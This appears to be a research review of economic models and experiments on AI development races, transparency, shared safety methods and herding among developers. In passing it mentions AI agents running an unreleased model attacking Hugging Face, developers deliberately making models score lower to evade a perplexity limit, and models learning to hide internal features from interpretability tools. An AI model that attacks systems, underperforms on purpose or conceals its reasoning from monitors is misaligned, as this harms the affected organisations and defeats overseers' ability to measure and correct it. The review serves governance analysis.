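Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in a race between two states for a military technology. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20.

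When capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are close cut their precautions, and states that discover they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are very decisive. In the case they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when *m*, which measures how decisive a small lead is, rises above about 6. Below that, a close competitor gains too little from cutting corners.

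The Cold War provides examples of both effects. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which showed American leaders that they were narrowly behind. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. In the missile race of the same period, secrecy made the race worse. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The American total had passed 1,000 by 1965.

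Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects can happen but not how often they do. In the missile race, the Americans were also acting on false information, since accurate figures would have shown that they were ahead. An AI developer that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could provoke its competitors in the same way.

It is hard to say how decisive a small lead is in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to matter more when a new technology is a version of an existing one, because effort then produces more predictable results. Most new frontier models are versions of existing ones. But several AI companies can prosper in the same market, and a company that releases its model a month after a rival does not lose everything.

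In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI developers can cause accidents long before anyone wins, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. The researchers also consider the case where the loser's precautions matter, and find that it makes races more dangerous. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions counted (unless that level was already at the maximum). Each side chooses less safety because it bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

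### When a competitor can see a company stop

In both of these models, each side chooses its precautions once and cannot react to the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can react to each other. Each advances at the same speed until it stops, after which it cannot restart. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its competitor's.

The more advanced of the two companies' technologies determines the hazard rate, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If both stop developing, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

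For example, suppose a company's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, while the hazard rate starts at 5% a year and doubles every year. After two years the hazard rate reaches 20%, and from then on a company will want to stop if its competitor has stopped. If each company can see instantly when the other stops, either can stop at that point and expect the other to follow at once. The race therefore cannot continue beyond two years in any equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which neither company gains by changing its own.

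Even so, the race lasts longer than the companies would like. If each company's progress also cuts the other's profits by 10% a year, advancing together adds only 10% a year to both. They would do best to stop after one year, when the hazard rate reaches 10%. They continue for a second year because each ignores the loss it causes the other.

Companies rarely see what a rival is doing instantly, so a company that stops first loses ground until its competitor notices, and it remains exposed to the risk its competitor is creating. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping may still be one too. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, this happens only if the average delay is more than 15 times as long as a continued race would take, on average, to end in disaster. The threshold is this high because each company is certain that the other is rational and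 will stop once it sees a reason to.

### Three levels of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then remove that certainty. Each company now thinks its competitor might be of a kind that never stops, and trust is the probability it gives to the competitor being willing to stop. There are three zones:

- With low trust, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, there are two possible outcomes. Companies that are willing to stop may do so immediately, or neither may ever stop.
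- With high trust, stopping first can be worthwhile, and two willing companies become much less likely to race forever.

In the same example, with an average detection delay of two units, the low zone ends at a trust of about 9% and the high zone begins at about 17%. These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example that even a small chance of a joint stop is valuable. If each company gives the other a 50% chance of being willing to stop, the probability that two willing companies race forever is at most about 4%.

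Detecting sooner that a competitor has stopped makes it more attractive to stop first, because a willing competitor will follow sooner. But faster detection can also undermine an agreed stopping date. It makes waiting less risky, so a company may keep racing past the date until it has checked that its competitor has really stopped.

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to a company with a trust of about 8%. Payoffs are multiples of what the company now earns per unit of time.

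| Average detection delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait to see the competitor stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4, the company does best to stop on the agreed date. With a delay of 1, it does better to wait, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worse for a company than racing, and both companies race forever. With a delay of 0.25, stopping first is better than racing, but two companies willing to stop could still race forever with a probability of up to 56%.

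In this example, faster detection causes this reversal only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Different figures would move the range, but the effect seems too narrow to be a good argument against monitoring in general. It does suggest that modest improvements in monitoring will not solve the problem for companies that deeply distrust each other.

### When pacing pays

Real companies can slow down without stopping, and they can speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for both. Each of two companies chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk until the most capable model gets ahead of safety research. From then on, both companies face a risk at every moment (a hazard rate), even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

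A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its competitor's progress lowers them at a rate β. If two tied companies race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If they pace themselves to match safety research, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and they face no risk. With a discount rate *r* and a constant hazard rate λ, the two outcomes are worth

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

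racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard rate λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Suppose safety research moves half as fast as a racing company, so *g* is 0.5, and α − β is 0.04. Profits then grow by 4% a year with racing and 2% with pacing, and a hazard rate of 0.02, or about 2% a year, cancels the gain from racing.

A hazard rate of 2% a year gives about an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. At half that rate, the chance is nearly 10%, and the companies would still prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about harm to others. The public would probably want the companies to slow down well before the hazard rate reached the threshold.

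The inequality compares two outcomes for tied companies that start level with safety research. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when both companies would prefer pacing, so the inequality is not the full equilibrium condition. Racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard rate exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 5% a year if α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. At hazard rates between 2% and 5%, the companies may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.

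A company that slows down while its competitor is committed to racing gives up growth for only a temporary reduction in risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down this way earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is small, but enough to keep both companies racing. A credible signal that the other company will slow down too could therefore be very valuable in this middle range.

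How far safety research lags at the start also matters. With the same 6% discount rate and 3% hazard rate, tied companies in the model will pause for up to about five years while safety research catches up. If catching up would take longer, they prefer to race. The model therefore gives a reason to begin pacing early, since companies that let the gap grow too large may lose their incentive to close it.

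### Hidden internal models

Developers often use a model internally before anyone outside knows how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay *L* between building a model and deploying it, during which competitors cannot observe it. A company that promises to pace but secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its competitor can respond. With a one-year delay and *g* at 0.5, that lead would be half a year.

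How much this matters depends on the danger. With the same profit figures and discount rate, and a hazard rate of 3%, companies can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about nine years. The limit falls to about four years at 2.5% and ten months at 2.1%. At 5% or more, any delay is tolerable. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing. But it is also an equilibrium for both companies to race, whatever the delay, so a short delay makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

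Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model creates neither profit nor risk until its developer deploys it. That is doubtful for AI, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running an unreleased model, and internal models can speed up a company's own research. Hidden models are therefore more worrying than the calculation suggests.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a company, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. Tiered disclosure would reduce this risk, since an evaluator could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without telling competitors how far it had got.

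### Why the models disagree

| | What a company learns | How it can respond | Effect of knowing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The other side's capability | It cannot; it chooses once | Usually more dangerous, but safer when capability matters little and enmity is low |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The other side's capability | It cannot; it chooses once | More dangerous only if small leads are very decisive |
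| Fudenberg and Koh, July | Whether its competitor has stopped | It can stop permanently | Limits the race, with an exception at low trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Its competitor's past progress | It can change speed at any time | Makes pacing easier to sustain |

The effect of knowing a rival's progress depends mainly on whether companies can respond to each other. If each company chooses only once, news that a competitor is close can only change how many precautions a company takes. When companies keep watching each other, each can hold back only as long as the other does, so a company that considers cheating must expect its competitor to speed up as well.

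AI development is closer to this second situation. Companies release models every few months, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. But very rapid progress could reduce the race to a single round, as Askell and colleagues warned. Transparency would then be least reliable when the danger was greatest, which is another reason to set up monitoring early.

All four models assume that a disaster hurts everyone. If it harmed only the company that caused it, a competitor that saw that company stop would have no safety reason to do the same, and might even welcome the accident. The only experiment to test such a race directly used this kind of private risk.

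### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

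*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the full payoffs. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 each in that round, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players could lose everything they had earned, with a probability equal to their share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

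These rules make small leads decisive. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that player's risk of losing everything is only 10%. The player's expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if both had always chosen Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. Players in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made after the first round. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if the other player had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

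The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of that player choosing Unsafe. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' opening choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of choosing it again rose slightly with a larger lead.

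The experiment supports the idea that people answer risky behaviour with risky behaviour. This tendency could help or hurt, since players may also answer Safe choices with Safe ones. But the experiment does not test the effect of transparency, because the groups differed only in their maximum risk. A useful next experiment would hide the competitor's position from some pairs and the competitor's choices from others. It would also make both players lose their winnings if either has a disaster.

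AI models are not yet good substitutes for human players in such experiments. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same race and found no common strategy. Some models could repeat the rules correctly but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating the payoffs.

### Perplexity as a capability limit

These results bear on a proposal that Altman and Brockman made on 30 November 2026. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first, it would mainly have to show that it could reliably monitor its model.

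OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. It also says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI was in much the same position as the company that stops first in *Racing to Ruin*. Agreed limits would help if they gave each company good reason to expect the others to slow down too.

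OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and decided to publish its own progress on it even though that information is commercially sensitive.

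Pachocki, whose essay of 22 November laid the groundwork for the proposal, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between developers, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,250. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has one of about 5.3 and looks much better. Developers could avoid this by measuring performance per character on the same hidden text.

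Other problems are harder to fix. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

The most serious problem may be that perplexity misses some improvements. A company that had reached a perplexity limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while its perplexity stayed the same. Its competitors would wrongly think it had slowed down, as they would if it were hiding an internal model. A limit would also give a company near it a reason to game the test by making its model look weaker than it was, whereas companies normally want high scores on capability tests.

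If companies publish perplexity figures, their competitors can see how close the race is. This could encourage companies to cut corners on safety if small leads are decisive, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. To check compliance with a limit on perplexity, an outside evaluator could instead test each model privately and announce only whether it was within the limit. The evaluator could also check how much reinforcement learning a company was doing and test how well its models carried out long tasks, which perplexity does not measure directly.

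Altman and Brockman have left open how anyone would enforce the limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, companies can enforce pacing without a regulator, because each will start racing again if it catches the other cheating. This works only if the companies discover cheating quickly. If evaluators checked every three months and safety research moved at half the speed of a racing company, a company that cheated just after a check could gain about six weeks on the others before they found out.

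## Does shared safety work reduce risk or let developers move faster?

A company that keeps all its promises may still move faster once competitors share their safety methods with it. The methods may also help it build more capable models (capability spillover), or the company may feel safer and so take more risk (behavioural offset).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may have caused both spillover and offset. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also more useful. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. A company can limit spillover by choosing carefully what to share, but offset is harder to avoid because it can happen even when a method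 improves only safety.

### How much each kind of information helps a competitor

| What a company shares | How it could help a competitor build | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Attack report | May reveal what the attacked model can do | Low |
| Test set | Gives the competitor a target, and sometimes ways to get better performance from a model | Low for the questions, higher for the testing techniques |
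| Training method | Can make the competitor's own models more useful | Often high |
| Interpretability tool | Shows how a model works inside, and may help engineers control what it learns | Low for inspection, possibly high in training |

Sharing test sets for dangerous abilities can also help developers improve their products, because these tests have to bring out the best a model can do, and the techniques for this also work in products. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their models' standing instructions.

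Some safety tests mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared results across dozens of chat models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A developer can raise its score on such a test just by building a more capable model. Companies could check for this correlation before adopting a common test.

Training methods can also help people who want to misuse a model. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that techniques for controlling a model's behaviour in detail may increase the risk of misuse, and recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of that risk. Companies could attach a similar assessment to methods they share privately.

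Interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a model, can also help developers advance capabilities, depending on how they are used. A company that inspects a finished model learns mainly about its safety. But Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes using such tools during training to predict and change what a model learns from each piece of data. That could stop a model from learning to deceive, or help it learn a skill that customers will pay for. Some safety researchers call using interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique", partly because a model might learn to hide whatever the tool looks for. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on the technique as potentially very helpful for safety, but leaves open whether using it in frontier models would be good overall.

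### What companies can learn from rival governments

Bucknall and colleagues studied cooperation on AI safety between rival states, such as the United States and China. They identify four risks:

- It may advance the most capable AI in the world.
- It may help a rival catch up.
- It may expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It may give a rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

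Bucknall and colleagues then compare four areas of work. Common protocols and methods for verifying claims, such as how much computing power a developer used, look safest because the parties can mostly check or write down what they already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster can serve any project. Evaluations are also riskier because they may require access to the models themselves or to secrets about weapons and hacking. They do not compare the benefits, so the safest area to share may not be the most useful.

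In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An AI developer could similarly share monitoring software that works on any model without revealing how it trains its own models.

The ranking probably holds for companies too, with trade secrets in place of state secrets. Sabotage is less likely between companies that answer to the same courts. Protocols need more care because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, both states and companies have used standard-setting to advance their own interests.

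A company's caution about its secrets only partly protects the public from the risks of sharing safety work. The company mainly fears that a competitor will catch up, so it has little reason to object to sharing a method that makes every member of a group faster. The public has more reason to object, because it speeds up the whole field.

### How better safety can increase risk

Economists use the term "risk compensation" for people responding to safety improvements by taking more risks. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies in other fields found little or no such effect, but there is strong evidence of it in NASCAR racing. NASCAR is a closer comparison to competing AI developers than ordinary driving is, because a racing driver can gain a lot by going slightly faster.

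*Notes on risk compensation* shows how safety work can lead a developer to take on enough extra risk to outweigh the original improvement, even without competition. In its model, outsiders do an amount of safety work *S*, and a developer then chooses how capable to make its model, *C*. The probability of avoiding disaster is exp(−*C*/*S*). The developer gets *C* + *k* if there is no disaster and 0 if there is one, where *k* is the value of carrying on without the AI. The developer's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, as long as *S* is greater than *k*.

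If *k* is 0, doubling the safety work doubles the capability and leaves the risk of disaster at 63%. If *k* is 1, raising safety work *S* from 2 to 4 raises the chosen capability from 1 to 3 and the risk from 39% to 53%. The developer had limited capability because it had something to lose, and better safety makes more capability worth the risk. But if capability above 1 were not useful, the developer would stay at 1 and the risk would fall to 22%. The post expects that in practice added capability will usually offset only part of the safety gain, because such limits exist and developers take time to respond.

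Competition makes the problem worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and others in which everyone receives a safety breakthrough and the risk stays the same, because companies use it to build more capable systems. Companies can't respond this way if they are already building the most capable systems they can, so for them a safety improvement always reduces risk. Shared methods may therefore help most with reckless companies and least with moderately careful ones. This conclusion is weaker if a safety method also raises the limit on capability, because reckless companies can then build more capable systems too.

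### How much of the gain a race gives back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the offset. In its model, three developers race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. A disaster at any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain.

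In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows each month by σ, the safety yield. After *t* months, this growth has multiplied the hazard at any given capability and speed by exp(−σ*t*). At the baseline σ of 0.086, a year of safety research cuts that hazard by about 64%. If σ were a quarter higher, the cut would be about 73%. Gan treats σ as given, but sharing better methods would be one way to raise it.

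A developer in the race accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over time) by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%, and 7.5 points of that come from the contest for the prize. If the developers jointly chose one research share to maximise their combined profit, the threshold would be only 0.25%.

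When the yield rises above the baseline, less danger remains, and an extra month removes less of it. Delay at the old speed is then worth less than 8.3%, so the developers speed up. The table gives Gan's results, with durations calculated from the paper's formula.

| Safety yield | Risk if research stays at 50% | Research share chosen | Duration of the race | Actual risk | Gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
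| Baseline | 75.0% | 50.0% | 18.0 months | 75.0% | |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61.3% | 16.9 months | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78.1% | 15.6 months | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95.0% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 44.0% | 29% |

In the second row, the risk would have fallen by 12.0 percentage points at constant speed, but it falls by only 8.9 because developers race faster. The lost 3.1 points are 26% of the potential reduction. The paper's figures therefore yield the range of 26–34%, and the risk still falls in every case. The percentage lost depends partly on the choice of scale. It is only 20–27% when risk is measured in cumulative hazard instead of probability.

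The range covers only yields above the baseline, and below it the effect reverses. At three quarters of the baseline yield, developers put 95% of their computing power into research, and the risk is 89.1%. Raising the yield to the baseline makes delay more worthwhile, so developers slow down by cutting that share to 50%, and the risk falls to 75.0%. The risk would have fallen only to 81.4% if they had kept the share at 95%. Better safety methods can therefore slow a race when safety research starts out weak.

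All these results depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. The 75% and 40% risk figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that the 40% figure would apply after a 12-month pause and used it to set the yield. Gan also assumed that developers put half their computing power into research, and set κ to the value that would make them choose that share. The size of the offset therefore follows from these inputs and is not an estimate of how companies behave.

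The paper fixes the share for safety research at 5%, so it leaves out another possible response, free riding. By the paper's formulas, if the yield rose by a quarter but every developer cut its safety share from 5% to 1.8%, safety knowledge would grow no faster than before.

In this model, pace affects risk much more than yield does. Doubling the yield leaves the risk at 44%, while having developers follow a common rule on research shares lowers it to 6% at the baseline yield by stretching the race to 69 months. If only one developer slows down, the risk falls only to 57%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason the extra time is so valuable. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before the next replaces it.

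Gan also finds that complete spillover would end the race. If every developer immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Publication delays, private research and foreign competitors would each weaken this result. Sharing only some findings within a small group would fall far short of complete spillover.

### Reasons to expect a smaller offset

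In their September model, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. With the profit figures used earlier and a constant hazard rate of 3%, companies may either race or pace if safety research moves half as fast as a racing company. If it moves three quarters as fast, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research lets a company grow faster without risk, so it has less to gain from racing. If the hazard instead grows steadily with the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how fast safety research becomes.

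In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made little difference to players' choices. If developers respond as weakly to the level of danger, little of the safety gain from better methods would be lost to faster development. This is weak evidence, because the players stood to lose only their winnings in a game, and companies can study their risks in far more detail.

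### When helping one developer backfires

Sharing with only one competitor also changes who is ahead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a related problem, in which an outsider makes computing power cheaper for some developers. Those developers can use the subsidy to improve either performance or safety, so it works somewhat like a shared safety method with a large spillover into performance.

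In the model, θ is the safety tax, the extra cost of making a system safe. The higher θ is, the more each gain in performance reduces safety. If a developer multiplies its spending on safety and performance by *c*, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by *c*^(α − θβ), where α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to spending. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all spending raises those odds by 19% when θ is 0.5 and lowers them by 16% when θ is 1.5. Cheaper computing for everyone therefore makes a race between identical developers more dangerous when the safety tax is high.

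A very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safe, because the others can no longer compete and the recipient can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can do harm even when it goes to the more careful developer, because its competitor cuts safety to keep up and the careful developer may not be able to offset the added risk. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidizing the less careful developer was better, because a lead eased the pressure on it and its careful competitor was less willing to cut corners in response.

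These results come from solving the model numerically at selected values, and some of them reverse at other values. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree widely enough about how hard safety is, it is better to help the developer that thinks safety is harder. Giving a safety method to all developers at once is less likely to backfire in this way, as long as they can all use it equally well.

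### The condition for a net benefit

Suppose a shared method reduces the hazard by a fraction *d* if nothing else changes. Developers then speed up, which raises the hazard by a fraction *b*, and spillover raises it by a further fraction *c*. Sharing still reduces the risk if

(1 − *d*)(1 + *b*)(1 + *c*) < 1

For example, suppose the hazard rate is 10% a year and a shared training method cuts it by a fifth, to 8%. If developers respond by moving faster and *b* is 10%, the hazard rises to 8.8%. If the method also makes their models more capable and *c* is 15%, the hazard reaches 10.1%, slightly higher than before sharing. With only one of these effects, sharing would still have reduced the hazard. An attack report with the same direct benefit would leave the hazard at 8.8% if developers moved faster but their models became no more capable.

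In Gan's case with a yield 25% above the baseline, *d* is about 28% and *b* about 9%. Spillover would have to raise the hazard by roughly another 28% to cancel the gain. Most attack reports and tests would fall well short of that, but a training method as commercially useful as RLHF might not.

Companies can keep *c* low by choosing what they share and limiting how it is used. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests ways to keep *b* low. One is to favour methods that make the models companies already plan to release safer, without making much more capable models seem safe enough to release. Another is to share evidence of danger, such as test results showing that a model is riskier than its developer thought, which gives the developer a reason to slow down.

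The effect also depends on how a company chooses its safety measures. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes some developers as willing to give up a certain amount of usefulness for safety and choosing the measures that reduce risk most within that limit. If such a developer accepts a 10% slower product both before and after it receives a better method, it gets more safety and *b* stays near zero. Other developers mainly want to satisfy regulators, staff or the public. They may ignore an effective method that nobody has asked for and adopt a weaker one that is easier to show to an auditor.

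## Do closely linked developers learn faster or repeat the same mistakes?

If several developers adopt the same safety method and it turns out to be flawed, all their models will share the weakness. Developers in close contact hear about good methods sooner, but they may also stop checking methods for themselves once they see what their competitors have chosen. This is herding, in which people follow others instead of their own evidence and many make the same mistake. Unlike lock-in, herding can happen even when switching would be easy.

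Researchers have studied herding with mathematical models and groups of volunteers. Their results conflict, partly because problems vary in difficulty and people learn from each other in different ways.

### How two early choices can mislead the rest

Abhijit Banerjee published a model of herding in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explains such models in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025). In these models, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. An information cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh anything a person's own evidence could show.

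Suppose six developers choose in turn between two safety methods, A and B. A is better, and each developer runs a private test that favours the better method 70% of the time. The first two tests favour B, so both developers adopt it. The third developer's test favours A, but the developer can infer from the earlier choices that two tests favoured B, so it adopts B too. The fourth developer knows that the third would have chosen B whatever its test showed, so it learns nothing from that choice and faces the same two-to-one evidence. All six developers can therefore end up using B even if the last four tests all favour A.

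The first two tests both favour the worse method 9% of the time. If the first two developers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the next two are in the same position as the first two were. In a long sequence, about 15% of cascades settle on the worse method, assuming that a developer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own test. If fifteen developers instead published their test results and followed the majority, they would choose the worse method only 5% of the time.

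It therefore matters whether developers share their evidence or only their decisions. When a company announces a new safeguard without publishing its tests, competitors learn what it chose but not how strong the evidence for it was.

Zollman reports that groups in laboratory versions of this game also fail to make full use of their members' information. Some people help those who choose after them by sticking with their own evidence when, in theory, they should follow the crowd. Others make the problem worse by treating late choices as fresh evidence. In one experiment, participants did not always break a cascade even when they had strong enough evidence to justify doing so.

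Developers also have a reason to use the same safeguards as their competitors, because a developer can defend itself more easily after a safeguard fails if others used it too. It may therefore choose the common safeguard even when a different one did better in its own tests.

### Zollman's model of researchers who share results

Publishing the evidence does not always solve the problem. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman describes four medical researchers considering a new treatment. They put the chance that it is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so only the last two test the new one.

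The new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Once all four researchers see both results, they use Bayes' theorem to lower their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now expects it to be better, so they stop testing it. Further work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake.

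Two such results have a 16% chance of occurring together. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 56%. She would have continued testing and might have discovered the error.

Zollman turned this into a simulation with up to ten agents. One option succeeds 50% of the time, and everyone knows it. The other succeeds either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and the agents do not know which. In the simulations it is the better option. Each agent starts with a random belief, and every round has three steps:

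1. Each agent tries the option it thinks better 1,000 times.
2. It sees its own results and those of the agents it has ties to.
3. It updates its belief with Bayes' theorem.

A run ends in failure when every agent has gone back to the familiar option, because the agents can then get no new information. It ends in success when every agent is more than 99.99% sure that the new option is better.

Zollman compared a ring, in which each agent has two neighbours, with a wheel, which adds ties from one agent to all the others, and with a fully connected network. Agents in the ring found the better option most often and those in the fully connected network least often, but the fully connected network was fastest and the ring slowest. He then tried every network of three to six agents. In networks of six, density predicted failure better than any other common measure of a network's shape.

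Dense networks fail more often because a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once. In a fully connected group of six, about four times as many agents changed their choice after disappointing results as in the most reliable network of that size. In a sparse network, only a few neighbours see the bad results. The others keep testing, and their later results can correct the error.

The only lasting mistake in this model is to give up on a good new option too early. If the new option is worse, learners in every network eventually drop it. The corresponding danger for AI developers is that all of them abandon a promising method, such as an unfamiliar way of monitoring a model, after a few early failures. They may still prefer a dense network when speed matters most. For example, once attackers are using a jailbreak, a decent fix this week is probably more useful than a slightly better one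 next year.

### When fewer ties stop helping

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a much wider range of settings. They ran each one at least 10,000 times and found that the ring's advantage often disappeared.

The size of the difference between the two options matters most. After an agent tries an option 1,000 times, its observed success rate is typically about 1.6 percentage points from the true one, so chance can easily hide a difference of 0.1 points. With ten agents, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%.

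Larger groups also gained less from a sparse network. With 100 agents, the fully connected group succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. The ring's advantage grew when agents collected less data in each round. The fully connected network was never more accurate than the ring in these simulations, but in most settings it was equally accurate and much faster.

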